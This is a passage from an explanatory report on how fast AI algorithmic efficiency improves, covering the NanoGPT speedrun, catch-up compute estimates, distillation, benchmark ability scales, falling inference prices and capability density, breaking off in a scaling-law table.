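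Other evidence suggests that the paper understates the role of scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies of mixture of experts that found much more than a twofold gain. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning for reasoning to be scale-dependent, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes. No one has yet measured this as cleanly as the gains in pretraining.

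If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the 21,400-fold gain would have been 155-fold, and most of that would still have come from replacing the LSTM. Forethought spreads the 155-fold gain over the eight years from 2017 to 2025 and finds that efficiency doubled about every 13 months, rather than every seven. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. The choice of years therefore affects the result almost as much as the experiments do, and it matters even more in the best public record of progress at a fixed scale.

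### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The models have about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. The contest started from a 2024 program by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes. Because the scale and data are fixed, larger runs and better text cannot raise the measured efficiency.

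From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. At face value, this is about 6.5-fold a year, far faster than estimates of 1.6-fold or threefold. Gundlach calculates only 1.61-fold a year from the same contest because he treats Karpathy's starting point as a stand-in for the methods of 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026.

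The two rates differ so much because the early contestants were mostly catching up. They applied several years of other people's research within a few months, while Gundlach's calculation spreads the gains from that research over several years. METR classified every record by the source of its main idea, with help from an AI programming tool. For the first 20 records, up to January 2025, contestants mostly imported or adapted published techniques, such as rotary encoding. One contestant got a 30% speed-up by switching to a newly released software library. Over the whole period, imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the full 31-fold gain.

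| What the rate includes | Total gain | Years | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records, over the contest's own period | 31-fold | 1.8 | 6.5-fold |
| All records, spread over 2019–2026 | about 30-fold | 7 | 1.6-fold |
| Records from January 2025 to April 2026 | 2.3-fold | about 1.25 | about 2-fold |
| Only ideas invented in the contest | 1.6-fold | 1.8 | 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach's estimate including better use of data, 2019–2026 | about 300-fold | 7 | 2.2-fold |

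The records since January 2025 are probably the most useful guide to the current pace, because contestants had by then imported most of the easy methods. A later analysis by METR (2026) found that these records cut training time by another 57%, with no single record contributing more than 8%. Progress was somewhat uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds. Later gains also took far more work than early ones. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates of the hours behind each record to calculate that a 1% speed-up cost about $200 in labour before January 2025 and about $2,500 afterwards. Both figures are rough, and the earlier one excludes what other researchers spent inventing the methods that contestants imported.

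Some of the contest's gains would probably also appear in large commercial models. Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that came out of the contest, was later used in the much larger Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The speedrun's improvements also gave only slightly smaller gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But contestants can tune a method to one model size and one target loss, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, says that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale. The contest's rate could therefore overstate general progress. However, a rate measured at a fixed scale also leaves out any extra benefit that a method would bring in larger runs.

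Most of the reduction in time reflects fewer operations. Gundlach had AI tools estimate the FLOP count of each record and found that savings outside the count, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed only about 1.1-fold over the contest. Karpathy's starting program was already well optimised, which left little room for gains of that kind. It also benefited from modern training text. Including better text and better decisions about how much of it to use raises Gundlach's total since 2019 from about 30-fold to about 300-fold. The evidence for this extra factor is uncertain, partly because OpenAI never published how many passes it made through the training text for GPT-2.

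Gundlach calls the match between the speedrun's 1.61-fold figure and the laboratory experiments' 1.58-fold suspiciously close. The laboratory figure includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, while every speedrun model is a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, when both methods should measure much the same thing, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, but the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations, and that over-tuning for the contest explains some of the difference.

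### Larger runs, measured progress and who gains from it

On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, when compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM rises about 1.6-fold a year. If a race doubled compute growth to 8.4-fold a year, that figure would be about 2.1-fold on the same curves, even without a new idea. The extra gain would be an advantage over anyone still using LSTMs, but the leading developers had all stopped using them by 2022.

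The benefit of a new idea also depends on the size of the training run. A university group that trains a model with 10¹⁹ FLOP gains much less from the transformer than a company that uses 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped builders of large models more than builders of small ones. A developer with more compute than its competitors therefore also gains a lead in measured efficiency, even without any secret method.

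A large budget might also help in finding the methods. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, argues this based on work with Jack Sanderson and other colleagues. They surveyed successive models from several families, including GPT and Llama, and divided innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. On a model of 165 million parameters, three innovations that help at any scale together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. From the literature, they estimate that the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Josephson infers that companies with the most compute have an important advantage in research, because they can test ideas at a scale where the benefits show.

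Commenters on his essay objected that a method can be most valuable at large scale and still be easy to discover at small scale. One said that researchers first developed the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention (a way to save memory when a model is in use) with around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude less than the largest runs when the essay was written. The commenter also noted that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method in the team's experiments. It gave no gain in training, but it is meant to make finished models more efficient to run, and the team did not test that. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much compute it takes to find an important method.

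Gundlach and colleagues' results support both sides, each in a different case. Even in tiny models, the transformer was at least six times as efficient as the LSTM, so a small laboratory could have noticed the advantage. The flaw in the Kaplan rule had almost no effect at 10²⁰ FLOP, and would have been very hard to find without larger runs or a careful extrapolation from many small ones. The speedrun supports the commenters' view. Its contributors developed Muon using a very small model. Two of the most prolific told METR that they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

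Josephson had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that what leading companies call a small experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, more than most independent researchers can afford. Forethought adds that growth in compute makes scale-dependent methods harder to miss. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would then have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin. A compute race could speed up real discovery this way, but the argument is a thought experiment, and no one has measured how often this happens.

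In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Tom Davidson questions how much scale distorts the figures that AI companies rely on. He considers whether AI systems could set off runaway progress by improving their own algorithms while the supply of chips stayed almost constant. Past gains that depended on growing compute would be a poor guide to such a period. Davidson accepts this objection but argues that how much it matters depends on the age of the method used for comparison.

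In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its successor with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, the company calculates that matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so it reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of the larger run, it could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If matching this smaller model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at equal compute is 2.5-fold, and the larger run inflated the reported gain by about a third.

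The LSTM curves suggest that the distortion over a single year would usually be modest. Even for a method whose advantage grows as steeply as the transformer's, tripling compute would inflate the measured gain only about 1.5-fold. Once the previous year's model includes the method, it no longer adds to the gain measured in the next comparison. Gundlach and colleagues instead keep the LSTM as the reference throughout, so the effect of larger runs builds up over many years. If companies compare their methods every few months, as Davidson thinks they do, the bias should be smaller still.

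This answer does not resolve the problem for public estimates that cover a decade, such as Ho and colleagues', and it relies on Davidson's guess about what companies do in private. He has heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains and supposes they come from comparisons of this kind. To check this, outsiders would need to know how the newest methods perform with the previous model's compute, and Davidson asks companies to publish those results.

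## How fast does the training compute needed to match an earlier model fall?

Aaron Scher estimates that the training compute needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. His analysis, which MIRI published on 24 December 2025, measures catch-up progress. Other methods give lower estimates, mostly factors of 5 to 20 a year, and all of them are very uncertain.

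### Why following is easier

A developer trying to match an earlier model knows that the result is possible, and often roughly how the first developer achieved it. Anson Ho gives an example from biology in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Within about seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and before DeepMind had published the details, a small academic team built a system that came fairly close. It scored about 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Ho roughly estimates that it took half the compute. Similarly, after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

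Methods also spread through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Training text gets better, partly because developers can use existing models to write or filter it. Distillation helps developers most directly.

### How distillation works

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the one token that actually came next in the text. In distillation, a stronger model, called the teacher, reads the same text, and the weaker one, the student, learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. The student's loss for each token is

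loss = −Σ p(a) ln q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Ordinary training is the special case in which p is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Suppose a text reads "she poured a cup of tea". From "tea" alone, the student learns only that tea was right. A teacher would also give "coffee" a fair probability and "gravel" almost none, so the student learns more from the same text. This is one of several explanations for why distillation works, and according to Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, researchers have not agreed on one.

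People also use "distillation" more loosely, to include training a model on a chatbot's answers without seeing all its probabilities. This takes far less text than pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens by Ho's calculation, to pass on the abilities of its reasoning model R1 to smaller models. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on these examples scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1, while one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

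Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to measure when distillation saves compute. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training does at least as well. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is the better choice. A stronger teacher can produce a worse student if its predictions become too hard for the student to imitate.

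Distillation saves compute only if someone has already trained the teacher model. Estimates of a model's training compute usually leave out the teacher's, so a distilled model looks extremely efficient. It is unclear how much compute distillation saves across a broad range of abilities. Ho guesses the saving is several-fold, and much larger on single benchmarks.

### Scher's estimate

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He set thresholds every five points on the index. For each threshold, he found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He plotted these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a straight line. The slope shows how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) the required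 compute fell each year.

| Score threshold | Record-setting models | Slope (orders of magnitude a year) | Yearly gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.93 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 17-fold | 8 |
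| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 30,000-fold | 8 |

Scher set the weights by his own judgement of how far to trust each line. He gave less weight to the lowest thresholds because the data include few weak models from before 2023. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, although smaller models had probably passed some of these already. He gave no weight to thresholds of 50 and above because he had at most two record-setting models and less than two months of data for each.

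The weighted average of the slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year. This is a little under 60-fold, which is where the 60-fold figure comes from, and it means the compute needed halves about every two months. The median slope, with the higher thresholds included, is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year. This is about 16-fold, so the compute needed halves every three months.

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from two lines. The weighted average would be about 25-fold a year without the 45-point line, and about 17-fold without both the 45-point and 25-point lines. The 45-point line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that efficiency did not really improve that much in a week. The 16-fold figure is much less sensitive to such cases.

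As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction. At 57-fold a year, a reduction of that size would take 7.1 months. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering and produced about seven times as many tokens on the benchmarks. The extra compute during use therefore offsets part of the reduction in training compute.

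### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the results depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Many people believe that their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A model trained that way is easy to match with less compute, so Shah wanted separate rates for catching up with inefficient leading models and with efficient ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

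Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got 44-fold for the weighted average and 16-fold for the median. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he thought the drop from 57 to 44 was large for removing just two models. Scher conceded that many of the best models are missing from the data because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first to reach Grok 3's level and may well have used less compute. If so, including it would have made the 45-point line less steep.

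Shah also pointed to the spread of the results. When Scher used only the most reliable compute estimates, single thresholds gave anything from 1.15-fold to 19,400-fold a year. The method always picks the model with the least compute, so one estimate that is far too low can determine a whole trend line. A few such errors led to a figure of about 200-fold in an early version, and Scher then corrected them. Scher agreed that no particular number deserves confidence, but most of the results were still well above the threefold rate he had previously believed.

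Newer models may also score well for reasons other than better general ability. Shah thought their developers were more likely to have trained them with the benchmarks in mind, and that more test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as important limitations. The index also favours recent models because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that almost nobody trained models for in 2023.

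Scher and Shah disagreed about reasoning models. Scher counts reasoning training as algorithmic progress, just as an earlier study would have counted the transformer. Shah replied that training compute used to be a good stand-in for the cost of an ability, but no longer is when a model needs much more compute for each answer. Scher considers this a minor issue for dangerous uses, where a single success may cost very little. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah thinks the cost of use still matters for ordinary commercial work.

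Scher and Shah made similar forecasts. In September 2025, a DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that a year later, the least training compute used to reach 65 would be a twentieth of that, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth. Shah also agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress, although he thinks benchmark scores exaggerate the true rate. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% probability that it is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

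### A common scale for benchmarks

Models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, so it is hard to follow progress for long. Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, including Shah, address this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also from December 2025. They place models and benchmarks on one scale. A model with ability C should get the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

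score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Each benchmark has its own slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65, so their predicted scores on WinoGrande are about 83% and 93%. On a test with difficulty 2 and the same slope, the predicted scores would be about 40% and 66%, which separates the two models much better.

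Models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models were tested on both an old and a new benchmark, because those scores show how much harder the new one is. The researchers fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including only models with at least four scores. The fit does not use release dates or training compute. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, in different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI score, 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

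To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers related ability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of additional compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models differ mainly in size, so differences in ability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability, a bit more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. With this k, b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year among the most capable models. This lets k ln F fall by the same amount each year without any loss of ability, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, a year.

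The three Llama generations gave central estimates of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. The range is 1-fold to 50-fold, mostly because k, which measures how much compute contributes to ability, is uncertain. A lower k implies faster progress, because better methods must then account for more of the improvement. Scher objects that k is estimated from only twelve models.

The equation also holds k constant, so a better method saves the same factor of compute in a small training run as in a large one. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, however, the factor saved by the transformer varied with the size of the run. If newer methods have also raised k, savings would be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, and the sixfold figure would combine savings from both scales. The researchers did not have enough data to test this.

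The main estimate leaves out models known to be distilled, because the aim was to study the frontier. Scher thinks they should be included when measuring catch-up progress, since followers can and do learn from existing models. Companies often do not disclose distillation anyway. Including the known distilled models gave a fivefold estimate, almost the same as without them.

An appendix to the paper uses nearly the same method as Scher, but replaces his thresholds with bands of ability on the common scale. The median estimate was a tenfold fall in compute a year, and estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. The researchers trust this method less than their main one. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

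The paper also tests whether developers inflate their models' benchmark scores. Models rated 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on comparable benchmarks they do not report. This difference is equivalent to less than three months of frontier progress and was not statistically significant. The result makes it less likely that training for benchmarks explains most of the measured gain, but does not rule out a smaller effect.

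### Do these figures contradict the threefold estimate?

The two estimates mostly measure different things. Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate measures how the typical published model improved at predicting text from pretraining alone. Scher tracks the model that used the least training compute to reach each level of benchmark performance, and includes gains from distillation and post-training.

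*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* shows how much this choice matters by measuring both in the same data. Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Improvements shared by the whole field made the average model 7.5 times as efficient, a gain of about 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of the first and last periods they compared. The least compute needed to score 15%, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Over the two and a half years of data, those declines average about fivefold and 36-fold a year.

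| Study | Models compared | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | Average of all models | about 3.5-fold |
| Same | Cheapest at one score, major developers | about 5-fold |
| Same | Cheapest at one score, all developers | about 36-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable, without distilled models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Same | Cheapest in each band of ability | 10-fold (2 to 400) |
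| Scher, for MIRI | Cheapest at each score | 16-fold to 57-fold |

Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, so reasoning cannot explain the fast rates they found, but distillation may explain part of them. The last model in the 50-fold fall is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and Busbridge and colleagues list the Minitron models among those that benefited from distillation.

Which rate is useful depends on the purpose. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a single range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Its concern is how soon someone could train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster of chips. Catch-up progress is the right measure for that, because a follower can distill a model that someone else has paid to train. It is a poor guide to what the leading companies will achieve next, because distillation does little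 to extend what the best models can do.

Older catch-up rates look much slower, at about 1.7-fold to 2-fold a year for AlexNet, Megatron-LM and ALiBi. But AlexNet is an image classifier, and the rates for the two language models are based on perplexity, which misses most of what post-training adds. Scher's data begin with GPT-4 in March 2023, so they include no earlier period for comparison. One comparison that spans 2022 is between GPT-3, from 2020, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The newer model did much better on a broad knowledge test with about the same training compute. From such results, Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calculates a modest gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. This is a five-year average, so it would hide any change of pace within that period.

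## What do falling prices and smaller models show?

The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025, and better methods probably account for about a threefold fall each year. The number of parameters needed for a given score fell roughly tenfold a year. Both trends are about running a finished model, and a small model that is cheap to run can take more compute to train than the larger one it replaces.

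### From prices to algorithms

Companies seldom publish how much computation an answer takes, but they publish prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected old price lists from the Internet Archive and combined them with Epoch AI's records of the tokens each model used on three benchmarks. Multiplying tokens by price gives the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is a fairer measure than the price per token because reasoning models can be cheap per token and still produce expensive answers.

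The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. For the rest, the researchers fitted the equation

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ · t

where s is the score as a fraction and t is the time in years. The middle term accounts for differences in score, so the price of a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The factor was 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 11.7 on practice problems for the AIME mathematics contest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, it was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32.

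The researchers then made two corrections. First, they repeated the fit with open models only. Anyone can download an open model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Second, they assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing hardware falls by 30% a year, so they divided the result by 1/0.7, or 1.43.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice problems |
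|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (all models divided by open models) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |

For each benchmark, the first factor is the product of the last three. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall on the science questions and 48% on the mathematics problems. The two remainders are almost equal, but each comes from 35 data points or fewer, and the 90% intervals in the table are wide.

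The threefold figure also applies only to models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. When the fit includes all open models, the remainder drops to 1.9 for mathematics and 0.85 for science. The science figure would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. Developers may have designed many of those models for speed or other tasks.

### What the corrections can miss

The correction for competition assumes that open models sell at close to cost. A commenter on the group's earlier analysis, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, pointed out that small hosts may charge more than cost to signal quality, and that a host's price may reflect fast service rather than the cheapest possible. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), in contrast, argues that providers with spare capacity sell below marginal cost to win customers. A constant markup or subsidy would not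 affect the trend. But if margins on open models shrank during the period, competition also explains some of the threefold remainder.

The hardware correction uses one average rate for all chips and hosts. It does not remove gains from keeping chips busier or some of the savings from quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits. The group counts both as algorithmic, although they save no operations. The divisor is also slightly uncertain, because the group cites an Epoch AI estimate under a title about performance per dollar improving by around 30%. If the 30% is the improvement in performance per dollar, the divisor should be 1.3 and the remainder about 3.5.

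In the earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of hardware differently. They compared the prices of old and new open models in mid-2025, when hosts ran all of them on current chips. The price of the cheapest open model at a given MMLU-Pro score fell about 12-fold with each year of release date. A regression on a wider set of models gave a fall of only three- to fourfold per year. So the choice of models affects the estimate more than either correction does.

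Prices can fall without any gain in efficiency. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens to run and sells for $4, and a new rival forces the price down to $1.25. The price has fallen more than threefold, but each answer takes as many operations as before. Price falls that come from shrinking margins should stop when the price reaches the cost, whereas better methods can keep lowering the cost. Gundlach and colleagues found a likely example of shrinking margins among models scoring 40–60% on GPQA Diamond, where prices suddenly dropped but open models showed no matching fall.

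It is particularly hard to tell from falling prices whether the race that followed ChatGPT sped up research, because competition between sellers would have lowered prices either way.

### Why estimates of the price fall differ

Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that matched each of several older models on six benchmarks, and found that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and 12 cents in December 2024, with a fitted trend of a 40-fold fall per year. The steepest trends come from short periods. The price of matching GPT-4o on the same test fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months. Extending that trend, which is based on only four models, to a full year gives a fall of nearly 900-fold. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls were recent and may not last.

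Epoch AI's data also include price cuts for models that did not change. The price of using Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, fell from 20 to 13 cents per million tokens in four and a half months. Hosts may have run it more efficiently, bought better chips or accepted thinner margins, but the price alone does not show which.

*The Price of Progress* also finds that prices fell faster at higher levels of ability, by 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold for the lowest. New abilities tend to arrive in large, expensive models, which leaves later developers more room to cut costs. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per run, so the falling price of an existing ability is a poor measure of progress at the frontier.

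Data for 2026 suggest a slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined about 21,000 posted prices with an ability scale built from 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant ability fell about 40% (1.7-fold) a year. The entire fall came in 2025, mostly in steps, as companies released more capable models at close to the prices of older ones. From January to July 2026, the price rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell.

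Other estimates that include 2026 are higher. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to heavily used models and finds that prices fell about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

| Estimate | Period | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price trends | to early 2025 | Cheapest price per token for a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
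| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a benchmark run for a fixed score | 5- to 12-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | February 2024 to October 2026 | Price per token at constant ability, weighted by use | 3.3-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Price per token at constant ability, all models equal | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | from 2023 | Cost of completing a task | 13-fold |

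Part of the disagreement arises because some estimates track the price of the cheapest model and others the average price. This doesn't fully explain it, because prices for the cheapest models in Zhu's own data fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Zhu had too few of the models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold figure to test that figure. Over a longer period, from 2020 to 2026, Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years in the middle class.

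Benchmark scores are another source of error. Zhu found signs that six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked may have leaked into training data. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the analysis it cut the yearly fall in price from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. Unlike the ranking, the price trend depends on how much better one model is than another.

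Whether two models have "the same ability" depends heavily on the test, as a July 2026 release shows. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna did better than GPT-5.5 on 9 of 23 benchmarks and worse on the other 14. On one test of recalling details from long texts, Luna scored 41.3%, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%.

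### How capability density works

The main technical reason for a lower running cost is a smaller model, since each token takes about two operations for every parameter in use. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined capability density to measure how much ability developers fit into a given number of parameters. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Train six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. Fit their loss on the benchmark answers as L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β).
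2. Use larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a benchmark score. The small reference models mostly score no better than chance, so they cannot supply this curve.
3. Take the score of the model under study and work back through both curves to N̂, the size a reference model would need to reach that score after training on 1 trillion tokens.
4. Divide N̂ by the model's actual number of parameters.

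If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. Meta's Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, had reached about 3. The team that measured these densities also develops the MiniCPM models and used MiniCPM-3-4B's training text for the reference models.

Xiao and colleagues fitted a line to the highest density reached over time. In the preprint, which covers 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, that version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, density grows almost 11-fold a year.

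### Did density grow faster after ChatGPT?

Xiao and colleagues found that the logarithm of the record density rose by 0.0048 a day before ChatGPT's release and 0.0073 a day afterwards. The doubling time therefore fell from 144 days to 95, and the yearly gain rose from about 6-fold to 14-fold. They attribute the change to more investment and the spread of good open models, but did not test either explanation. The university's account of the published version repeats that growth sped up, but does not give these daily rates.

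The earlier slope is weakly supported. All 29 models in the preprint's main analysis date from Llama 1 or later, so none came out before ChatGPT. Most earlier open models scored too low on the five benchmarks to be useful. To compare the two periods, the team included models going back to GPT-3, from 2020, and used only MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They do not state how many earlier models they used or give a margin of error for either slope. The number of earlier models is probably small, and only models that set a record determine the line.

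Density is also very sensitive to training aimed at the test. If Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law held for benchmark answers, training text that lowered a model's loss on those answers by 5% would double the model's measured density. Xiao and colleagues excluded post-trained models for this reason, but they acknowledge that many developers now mix practice questions and similar material into pretraining. If this became more common after 2022, density would appear to grow faster.

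Distillation is a less likely general explanation. Xiao and colleagues compared small models made by distillation or pruning (removing parts of a network) with the larger models they came from, and all but one of the small models had a lower density. The exception, Gemma-2-9B, was one of the densest models in the study, so distillation could have raised the end of the record line even though it usually didn't raise density.

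More training text is the most likely explanation. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth in density largely to more and better text. Developers of the large models of 2020 and 2021 followed the Kaplan rule, which gives a low density. Some of the later speed-up may be a delayed effect of the Chinchilla correction, which came eight months before ChatGPT. Some may also come from a deliberate move since then to train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

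### Why a smaller model may cost more to train

Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law shows what this move costs. The first row below is the best division of 10²³ FLOP, and the two smaller models reach the same predicted loss by training on more text:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 30 billion |
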